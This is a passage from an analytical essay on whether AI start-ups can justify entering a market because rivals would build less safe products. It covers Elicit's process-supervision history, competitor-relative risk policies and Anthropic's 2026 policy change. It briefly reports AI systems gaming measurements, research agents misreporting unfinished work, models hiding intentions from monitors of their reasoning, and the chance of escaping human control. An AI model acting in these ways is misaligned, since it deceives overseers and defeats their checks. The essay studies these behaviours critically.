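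If she doesn't know what the rival will have next year, she can weight the outcomes by their probability. With a 10% chance that only the rival gets an 89% check and a 90% chance that neither product does, the entrant's product leads to about 400 more harmful actions on average. The two products average the same number of harmful actions when the rival's chance of getting the check is about 8%. Both Anthropic and OpenAI shipped automated checks in 2026, so an entrant that plans to go without one would need to be unusually confident that its rivals will too.

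For the inputs that affect only the size of the gain, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. Multiplying the extremes makes the range too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. Suppose the founder is 90% confident that p is within a factor of five of 1 in 1,000, and equally confident that the catch rate, the same for both products, is within a factor of three of 13.6%. Multiplying the extremes gives a gain between 91 and 20,400. If the two errors are unrelated and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range is about 190 to 9,500. This is still so wide that reporting 1,360 alone would claim far more precision than the founder has.

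### Revenue on a separate line

None of these figures includes the effect of the entrant's payments to AI developers. In the example with 20% new users, the entrant would report them like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions avoided among users who would have bought the rival's product | 1,088 a year |
| New harmful actions among users who would have used no AI | 3,670 a year, less what they would have done by hand |
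| Spillover | No figure without evidence of influence |
| New revenue to AI developers | What the entrant pays them for the 20% of users who are new, plus or minus any difference between its payments and the rival's for the other 80% |

Adding the last line to the others would require deciding how many broken builds or deleted files are as bad as a thousand dollars reaching Anthropic or OpenAI. That depends on how much the money speeds up AI development and how bad the speed-up is, and people who agree on every other line in the table disagree about both. A single total would hide that disagreement.

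All three lines depend on the share of users who would have had no AI. If that share is 30% instead of 20%, the gain from design falls to 952, the new harm rises to about 5,510 before subtracting mistakes made by hand, and new revenue rises by half. A founder who assumes too low a share will therefore make all three lines look better than they are.

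## Elicit and the research assistants of the large laboratories

The contract start-up is invented, but Ought made a similar argument about a real product. Ought, a non-profit laboratory with ten staff in 2022, built Elicit to help researchers find and summarise academic papers. It also hoped other developers would copy Elicit's design, which it considered safer than the usual way of building AI. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have since released their own research assistants, so there is now some evidence about whether Ought was right.

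### Judging the steps as well as the result

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways of building an AI system. Under outcome supervision, developers adjust the whole system until its final results score well. DeepMind's MuZero learned go, chess and shogi this way. One of its parts looks like a model of the game, but training adjusted all the parts together to win, so that part may not describe the game in terms a person would recognise. Under process supervision, developers check that each step is right. Ought compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it.

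Ought preferred process supervision for two reasons. First, outcomes are often unavailable. Nobody can train a model today on a vaccine's effects thirty years from now, but people can judge whether each step of a forecast makes sense. Second, a system trained on outcomes may learn to score well without doing what people want. Ought expected capable systems to end up fooling the measurement if that was easier than doing the task.

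With Elicit, Ought wanted to split each research question until the pieces were small enough for a language model to answer and for a person to check. Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, uses the example of a double-blind study, in which neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. The questions might break down like this:

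- Was the study double-blind?
  - Did the participants know which group they were in?
    - Did the study use a placebo?
      - Which paragraphs mention placebos?
      - Does this particular paragraph say there was one?
  - Did the researchers know?

At the lowest level, a model reads one paragraph and returns its confidence and the phrases it relied on. If Elicit wrongly calls a study double-blind, a researcher can trace the answers down to those phrases and might find that the model mistook a remark about an earlier trial for a description of the current one.

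Elicit was simpler in 2022. Ought's *Elicit*, a progress report from that spring, describes a literature review tool that combined about ten subtasks, such as ranking papers, summarising each abstract in a sentence and picking out the sample size. About 10% of the summaries misrepresented the paper, which Ought called unacceptable.

Participants in the question session doubted that splitting the work made it safe, because the small models could have bad aims. Ought replied that a small model with a narrow task has less room to hide knowledge and is easier to test. It conceded that it couldn't completely avoid end-to-end training. It also didn't defend Elicit by saying that it only gives advice, because it saw little difference between advice and action once AI becomes very capable.

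The case for Elicit differs from the case for the confirming tool, which makes a lawyer decide before anything happens. Elicit let researchers inspect the steps but didn't require them to, and much of Ought's argument was about training, which users never see. A researcher who read only Elicit's final summary reviewed no more than she would have with an ordinary chatbot.

### Why others would copy it

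Ought knew that programs for recognising images and processing language had begun as sets of separate, structured parts, and that systems trained end to end had replaced them because they worked better. To change this pattern, Ought needed a product that worked well enough to compete. It wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" of a better way to do certain complex tasks, one that others would adopt out of self-interest rather than for safety.

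In October 2023, shortly after becoming a separate company, Elicit described how this would happen. Users would learn that they could demand transparency, other companies would learn how to provide it, and the laboratories that train the models would support both.

In February 2024, Elicit argued that developers should look for "alignment windfalls", safety measures that also make the company money within about a year. The term contrasts with "alignment tax", the money or performance that a company gives up to make an AI system safer. Elicit's main example was its own method, because researchers who stake their reputations on a claim will pay for an answer they can trace.

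Rivals have a strong incentive to find profitable methods themselves, but Elicit replied that a safe and profitable method can go unnoticed until somebody demonstrates it, because start-ups look only a month or two ahead and keep their discoveries secret.

The windfall may also be smallest where process matters most. In *What's going on in AI?* (2026), part of an investor update, Elicit acknowledges that tasks whose results are hard to check are also harder to sell, because organisations like to buy things with measurable payoffs. A drug company that can't tell whether a ten-year forecast is right also can't easily tell that a careful forecasting tool is better than a careless one.

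### Whether Elicit would speed up AI

A reader of Ought's plan asked whether Elicit would help AI capabilities research more than safety research. Ought expected Elicit to reduce existential risk overall, by improving how people think about risks and by moving developers towards systems that are easier to align. It accepted that Elicit would contribute something to capabilities, but argued that a tool useful enough to speed up machine learning a lot would also be very useful to safety researchers.

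A research tool can speed up both safety and capabilities work and still do harm on balance. If Elicit saves every researcher an hour a week, and fifty people work on capabilities for each one who works on safety, capabilities research gains fifty times as many hours. In 2022 one user reported that Elicit was far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment, apparently because it didn't search the forums where many alignment researchers publish.

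Ought admitted that it wasn't yet doing well at favouring safety research, and promised to change its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits. Its better argument was that a literature tool would probably contribute little to AI capabilities compared with organisations trying to advance them.

None of this dealt with revenue, which mattered less when Elicit was free and trying out donations from its users. Elicit now sells subscriptions and pays the developers of the models it runs on. Whether those payments add to the developers' revenue depends on what Elicit's customers would otherwise have used.

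### The comparison product changed twice

Without Elicit, most of its users in 2022 would probably have searched Google Scholar and read the papers themselves. Ought's success stories described researchers finding papers that Google Scholar had missed. Elicit had no rival AI tool to displace, so the argument for judging it by its design didn't yet apply.

Elicit had direct rivals by February 2025. Google had released Deep Research in its Gemini app in December 2024, and OpenAI and Perplexity released tools with similar names in February. All three search the web for several minutes and write a report with citations. Elicit named them as competitors when it launched its own automated reports that month.

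OpenAI said at launch that it had trained its tool end to end, using reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. This is close to what Ought had warned against. But a side panel listed the steps and sources as the tool worked, so users could inspect a good deal. Google's tool showed the user a research plan to edit or approve before it started, which is the kind of checkpoint the contract start-up wants to sell. The design argument requires an unsupervised rival, and neither tool was one.

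Training on outcomes may still cause problems that a side panel doesn't reveal. Elicit co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller gives an example in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. His team asked several research agents, including Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit, to analyse about a hundred papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked how many papers they had analysed, models answered that they hadn't done them all. Stuhlmüller blames training that rewards a finished report, which looks the same whether or not every paper was analysed. This is one anecdote from a competitor, and he didn't say how Elicit did. He also called his account of how the large laboratories train their models speculation.

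His argument about literature searches doesn't depend on the anecdote. A user can test a model's program by running it. But to check a model's answer that no published paper refutes a claim, she has to know where the model searched and which papers it opened.

Among Elicit's newer customers, Byun says, the product often replaces drug companies' spending on services, meaning work that people do for them. The alternative for those customers is closer to a team of human reviewers than to ChatGPT. They therefore resemble the law firms that would have used no AI, even if every step of Elicit's work can be inspected.

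### How Elicit became more autonomous

Elicit's releases show considerable drift.

| Date | What Elicit does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Runs about ten fixed subtasks | Reads the results paper by paper and asks further questions |
| February 2025 | Searches, screens papers, extracts data and writes a report | Can see and edit every step, and sees an exact quotation for each claim |
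| December 2025 | Writes its own program of research steps and runs it | Answers questions at the start, can watch, and asks for changes afterwards |
| August 2026 | Also uses patents, regulatory databases and a company's own data, and makes slides | Can follow the methods in real time and check citations for each sentence |
| September 2026 | Repeats research tasks on a schedule | Approves the instructions and schedule, then gets updates by email |

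Elicit (2025) describes the December version as more flexible but still systematic. Elicit (2026) advertises that scheduled tasks provide updates "with no active involvement". The user was once something like a collaborator, but now she gives approval at the start and observes from then on. She can still check each update before using it, and a mistaken literature summary does less immediate damage than a contract sent to the wrong company.

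The training half of Ought's case has faded further. In January 2025 Elicit published an essay arguing that reinforcement learning can't produce safe, long-term intelligence. Around March or April the company started rebuilding its product on AI agents, and Stuhlmüller now says all the models are trained on outcomes. Elicit still fine-tunes some models for efficiency, but he says it isn't trying to train one on this kind of reasoning.

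Instead, Elicit controls how the models work together. An agent writes its plan in a small programming language that Elicit designed, and Elicit's software runs the plan exactly as written. If the plan is to screen 10,000 papers for a particular side effect, Byun says, the software applies the same process to the fifth paper as to the 9,999th. Ought had allowed for something like this in 2022, when it predicted that most systems would end up between process and outcomes. A researcher can check that every paper was screened, but the model's internal workings during each check are as opaque as in any rival's product.

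In the 2022 session, Ought said that balancing users' needs against its safety research was already difficult, and would probably be harder for a company that had to make a profit. The next year, Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Elicit started with $9 million in venture funding and raised another $22 million in 2025.

Elicit's choice of market shows the commercial pressure on it. In 2022 Ought wanted AI to be more helpful for research and planning than for persuasion. Elicit now says its best market is health economics, where drug companies estimate whether their products are worth the price. In its investor update, Elicit acknowledges that this work is largely about convincing authorities to accept a drug, and suggests it could offset the problem by helping regulators too.

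### Customers and accuracy

Ought reported that Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in the spring of 2022 and about 10,000 by August, when more than 45,000 people had tried it. Elicit's recent figures concern large customers. In April 2026 it had agreements with about 30% of the twenty largest drug companies, or roughly six. The published part of the investor update gives no revenue figure.

Elicit has tested its own accuracy several times, usually with good results. In 2025 it asked 17 researchers with doctoral-level training to compare reports on 29 questions in their fields, and found its own reports significantly better than those of OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. In a 2026 test covering 994 of Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence, Elicit found 95% of the relevant papers. It scored 97% on screening abstracts, 99% on screening full texts and 96% on extracting data.

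Splitting work into steps lets small errors accumulate, a problem Ought listed in 2022. If the screening scores are the shares of relevant papers that Elicit kept, about 91% of relevant papers passed all three stages (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99). That could still be better than a busy human reviewer, but a user who looked only at the 99% would overestimate how many relevant papers Elicit keeps.

A test from August 2026 is harder to interpret. On a benchmark of drug-development decisions that Elicit wrote, Elicit raised 76.7% of the important considerations and Claude Opus 5 raised 68.8%. Elicit says in its list of product updates that models "are trained on" this benchmark. In its launch post, it says that its harness, the software around the models, was trained to avoid reasoning mistakes, but it doesn't mention training on the benchmark. If Elicit did train on the test questions, the eight-point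 lead may mean very little.

Elicit, which sells the product, chose the questions or the measures in each of these tests. An independent researcher could give the same questions to Elicit, its rivals, and one of Elicit's underlying models running without Elicit's software. Comparing Elicit with that model would separate the design's effect from the model's. Stuhlmüller recalls that Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data more accurately than Gemini 3 Pro, but that the evidence directly supported Gemini's claims more often.

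Elicit's launch posts also describe what users can inspect but not how often they inspect it, so the scorecard's rows on planted errors are still blank for Elicit.

### What rivals adopted, and how much Elicit caused

Rival products now have some of the features that Ought wanted to spread. *Beyond search* (Shiri, 2026) describes both Elicit and Consensus, another research assistant, as showing their search, screening and extraction steps. According to *LeapSpace goes live* (2026), the academic publisher Elsevier advertises traceable answers and "trust markers" for its own assistant. Stuhlmüller thinks Anthropic's recent workflows feature has properties similar to Elicit's programming language.

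AI assistants would almost certainly have begun citing sources without Elicit. OpenAI's WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found, existed before Ought set out its case in April 2022. DeepMind had also published GopherCite, which supports its answers with exact quotations. Chatbots that invent sources embarrass their makers, so every developer had a reason to add links. Elicit may have raised expectations of how precise citations should be. When it launched its reports in 2025, it complained that other tools linked to sources without showing which words supported a claim.

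OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, from 2023, found that a model trained to judge each step of a solution picked out correct answers more reliably than one trained only on final answers. OpenAI suggested that if the result held outside mathematics, the method could be "both more performant and more aligned". OpenAI was describing an alignment windfall nine months before Elicit's essay on the subject.

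OpenAI cited earlier work by Jonathan Uesato and others at DeepMind, and Uesato had commented on a draft of Ought's 2022 post. Ought also thanked Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, cited Ought's post but said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. Ought was one of several groups developing the idea and probably helped spread it. These links don't show that Ought led OpenAI to work on it sooner.

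The large laboratories don't seem to have made process supervision their main method since. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, gives a safety reason for part of this. Many researchers hope to catch misbehaving models by reading their written reasoning. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to hide its bad intentions, and researchers would lose that warning. Stuhlmüller's answer is to look at what the model did, such as which parts of a paper it opened, as well as what it wrote. A model that judges a study's reliability without opening the methods section has skipped a step, even if its explanation sounds sensible.

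The prediction that others would copy Elicit's training has mostly failed, and Elicit now depends on models built the other way. The prediction about inspectable products looks more accurate, but much of the shift toward them had other causes. Elicit shows that a company can sell research software with visible steps to demanding customers, which is part of what Ought meant by an existence proof.

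Public sources aren't enough to determine whether any rival added visible steps or better citations sooner because of Elicit. The best place to look may be the drug companies' questionnaires for AI vendors, since Elicit says it has had more than 500 conversations with the largest companies and outside advisers.

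## How the argument is misused and how to check it

Ought published its hopes for Elicit early, so outsiders can compare them with what happened. Founders don't have to do this. Anyone who wants to enter a market can say that a rival would have built something worse, and their money and job usually depend on that claim being accepted.

### An excuse that anyone can use

The maker of the sending tool could make the same argument by pointing to a tool that negotiates with the other side and signs the contract itself. A company can nearly always find a worse product to point to, so the fact that it makes the argument means little.

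The best reply is that a convenient claim can still be true. The contract founder has named a comparison product and given a percentage, and others can check both. If she can't say what finding would change her mind, a funder should give the claim no weight.

Even honest founders who go ahead will, as a group, overestimate the gap, because the optimists are the ones who build. Suppose ten founders each estimate how much more review their tool would get than a rival's, and the true difference is zero. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 31 points. The founder with that estimate is the most likely to build. She could correct for this by asking people who decided against building the same product how large a gap they had expected.

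### When many founders have the same idea

Suppose five start-ups each plan a confirming tool and compare themselves with the sending tool. All five enter, and each wins 18 of the ninety law firms. If each claims the ninety firms it would have won alone, their claims total 450 firms. But if any one of them had stayed out, most of its 18 firms would probably have bought a confirming tool from one of the other four. Each start-up's own effect is therefore close to zero, although the five together changed what ninety firms use.

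The downsides don't shrink in the same way. Five sales teams now call on the ten firms that were reviewing contracts by hand, and each one that signs up brings AI developers new revenue.

The first start-up can reply that its claim was valid until the others arrived. A founder who would be starting the fifth company should probably join one of the other four or find a different reason to build.

Critics also object that the entrant still pays the same model developers. A rival would have paid them too, but a careful design can raise the amount. Suppose the entrant and the rival would each earn $3 million a year from the same firms. The rival would spend 25% of that on running models, while the entrant spends 40% because its tool writes a reason for every edit. Model developers then receive $450,000 more a year because the entrant won. The entrant could reduce this by using a smaller model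 for routine clauses, and it should report the figure whether or not it does.

### Companies that measure themselves against rivals

The closest parallel that researchers have studied is in the safety policies of the large AI developers, some of which allow a company to consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards, a company can conclude that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six companies allowed for such comparisons: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

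The companies would be weakening safeguards, while the entrant proposes to enter with stronger ones. But both rely on the claim that the harm would happen anyway.

To make that claim, a company has to know what the competitor's model can do, how good its safeguards are, and whether total risk would stay the same. Williams and colleagues think all of this is very difficult to know. Anthropic wasn't sure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Competitors may keep their safeguards confidential, so a company can easily underestimate them. A contract founder can find this out more easily because she can buy the rival's tool, but she could still miss an automated check that runs on the rival's servers unless she tests the tool with planted errors.

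Total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. The first three rows of the table concern misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a weapon, and the last concerns accidents, such as harmful health advice.

| Condition | Why it may fail | How it could fail with contract tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actors know about the riskier model | They may only know a more famous one | Firms that had never heard of the sending tool learn about AI contract review from the entrant's advertising |
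| They can easily switch to it | Some models are harder to set up and run | The sending tool doesn't work with a firm's document system, but the entrant's does |
| Using two risky models together gives no extra benefit | Models can have complementary strengths | A firm edits contracts in the confirming tool and sends them with the other |
| The number of people exposed doesn't grow | Each new product can bring in new users | The entrant signs up firms that would have worked by hand |

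Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They expect the reasoning to fail more badly for risks from AI systems acting on their own. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, and escaped models might help each other. For a contract start-up, exposure matters most, because the harm from badly checked contracts grows with the number of contracts.

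Williams and colleagues argue that standards could still fall even if every company judged these conditions perfectly. One careless company could cause a sudden drop if its competitors felt free to match it. Standards could also fall through small steps, each defensible on its own. Comparison with a rival makes this gradual decline hard to see. Suppose that in the earlier example, none of the entrant's contracts go out unapproved, compared with 55% of its rivals'. If the entrant loosens its product by ten percentage points a year, half of its contracts will go out unapproved after five years, and it can still truthfully say that it is more careful than its rivals. The move to automated checks in coding agents and Elicit's shift towards scheduled research show how quickly a product can become more autonomous.

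The excuse may not work in court either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could say that the worker would have fallen ill without it, yet courts in some places would hold all of them liable. A company that recognised a risk, took precautions and later dropped them because a competitor had none would also struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. That could apply to an entrant that advertises how many errors its approval screen catches and then removes the screen.

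### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people understood this as a promise to pause, but an easily overlooked clause allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor reached the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

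Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the general commitment and made some delays depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. The standard for "highly capable" is demanding. In AI research, it meant a model that could make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

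Williams and Freund, also from GovAI, describe the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it begins with less strict safeguards and adopts stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It didn't weaken the safeguards it already had.

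Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its announcement also gives other reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they were dangerous, and longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were out. Governments had acted slowly, and the strictest security measures might be impossible for a single company. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

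The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead. He thinks Anthropic did better to admit it was changing the policy than to break it quietly later, but that it still broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company accountable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

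Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They value the regular public risk reports that Anthropic added, and prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They say the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

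Later events complicate the critics' case, because they are some evidence that the February change didn't end Anthropic's restraint. By July, Anthropic had added that it would strongly consider pausing even in situations the competitor rules don't cover. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and said that no particular safety problem had caused the six-week training delay. Thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic made an extended and costly pause, though people could reasonably disagree whether six weeks is extended.

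In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also applies the design argument to a whole company, saying Anthropic's founders believed the company's existence could reduce the overall risk from AI. He expects competition for staff to spread safer practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one.

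Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the field. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too. It is also hard to define a world without Anthropic for comparison, because its staff might have worked at OpenAI, started another company or left the field. A contract founder has a simpler version of this problem, because she and her designers might have added the approval screen to the sending tool if they had joined the company that makes it.

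### Whether it matters who does the harm

Some people object to the argument even when its numbers are right. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Glover (1975) says that "if I don't do it, someone else will" is very hard to challenge, especially for people who judge choices mainly by their consequences. He distinguishes it from other arguments that one person's act hardly matters, such as the claim that the person's share of the harm is too small to notice.

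Glover answers the claim that a contribution is too small to matter with an example in which a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next time, feeling guilty, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover's principle of divisibility counts each bandit's share of the harm even when it is too small to perceive. An entrant therefore can't ignore its payments to Anthropic just because they are a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue. It could still say that a rival would have paid the same amount, because the example doesn't cover a bean that somebody else was about to take.

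Kagan (2011) argues that when acts are harmful in large numbers but no single one seems to make a difference, a single act may still trigger the harm. If a butcher orders chickens 25 at a time, most purchases don't affect the orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. On average, each purchase adds one chicken. Similarly, an entrant's payments could affect AI development on average, even if they almost never change a particular decision.

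If everyone accepted the argument from replacement, people could use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of class notes on Glover's essay, describes one solution: keeping the idea secret from all but a few people with specialised knowledge. A founder can't keep the argument secret because she needs it to persuade funders. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) includes a different objection, that acting unfairly is wrong even if it burdens nobody. On this view, a start-up that skips a costly safety test because its competitors already run one acts wrongly even if the test would have found nothing.

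The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known counterexample in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Judged only by results, George should obviously take it. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and that George can't be expected to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans would make that useful.

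William MacAskill argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that it matters whether someone else would do the job instead. His main case is a person who takes a highly paid but morally controversial job to give much of the money away. If she turned it down, the employer would hire someone who would do much the same work and probably donate far less.

Founders can disagree about which case theirs resembles. A founder who thinks contract software is an ordinary business and worries only about its side effects can compare products without needing an excuse. But one who believes paying frontier developers is seriously wrong is in a position much closer to George's, and a good design doesn't remove that objection.

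Critics in online discussions of AI companies object more bluntly that the plan makes money from something harmful while being slightly less harmful than an imagined alternative. They compare it to buying from a factory farm that treats its animals a little better. They also suspect that a new AI company adds to the industry more than it displaces a rival, and that its safety advantage is small. The founder needs evidence to answer these doubts. If she can show what her customers would otherwise have used and that her users catch more mistakes, only the moral objection remains.

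### Setting the terms before launch

A funder or board can ask for that evidence by agreeing five things with the founder before launch.

1. The founder writes down the comparison product, the expected design gap and her evidence for both, with a date.
2. The company publishes the same review measures at fixed intervals, including the bad results.
3. The agreement sets a limit on the entrant's own drift that doesn't move when a rival gets worse.
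4. The funder names a person to check the figures.
5. Everyone agrees what follows from each result, and who can change the terms.

Anthropic's policy is a useful source of rules for the checker. Its outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and their organisations' success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. The contract should guarantee the checker's access to data, because the large developers have struggled to give the full access they promised. According to thezvi, the evaluators now working inside them don't get everything that employees would see, partly because the companies want to protect intellectual property.

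If comparison with other developers is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. A start-up's board could likewise vote on any launch that the founder justifies mainly by saying the rival is worse.

Changes to the terms should leave a record. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026 and lists the changes in each version. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target date of goals the company has completed or changed. A funder could go further and require its consent before the founder loosens any limit, since a limit the founder can rewrite alone gives little protection.

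An agreement for the contract start-up might look like this, with invented figures. A funder has promised $2 million, half at launch and half after a year. A contract is unapproved if it goes out without a lawyer deciding on each change, so clicking "accept all" doesn't count as approval. The 65% is the figure from the earlier comparison for the period before the next version of the sending tool arrives, which the founder expected after two years.

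| Measure | Founder's forecast | Result that counts as failure | Result in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who would have used no AI | 10% | Over 20% | 6 of 40 interviewed (15%) |
| Unapproved contracts, comparison products | 65% | No limit | 39.5% |
| Unapproved contracts, entrant | 10% | Over 20% | 18% |
| Design gap | 55 points | Under 25 points | 21.5 points |
| Planted bad clauses that people or automated checks stop | Entrant 50%, sending tool 30% | Entrant no better | 31 of 60 (52%) against 24 of 60 (40%) |
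| Share of revenue paid to AI developers | 25%, same as the rival | Over 5 points more than the rival | 28% against an estimated 25% |

The checker is a retired law partner who owns no shares in the company and receives a fixed fee from the funder. She reports that two results are inconclusive. With 40 interviews, the margin of error on the 15% is about 11 points, so the true share could be above the limit. The 12-point difference in planted errors has a margin of error of about 18 points. She asks for 60 more interviews and a larger test.

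The design gap has failed, mainly because the rivals improved. The sending tool added its approval screen after eight months instead of two years, which more than offset the effect of the model developer's assistant becoming more autonomous. The entrant has drifted eight points more than the founder forecast but is still within its limit.

Under the agreed terms, the founder hasn't broken any promise and can continue the business. But she has to stop presenting the product as a safety project, and the funder can't pay the second million from its safety budget. She may ask for credit if she can show that the sending tool's maker released the screen early because of her.

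The terms for drift are stricter. If the entrant's own figure had been 24%, the founder would have had 90 days to bring it below 20%, or the funder would have kept the second million. She couldn't have defended the 24% by pointing out that half of the contracts in the sending tool still went out unapproved.
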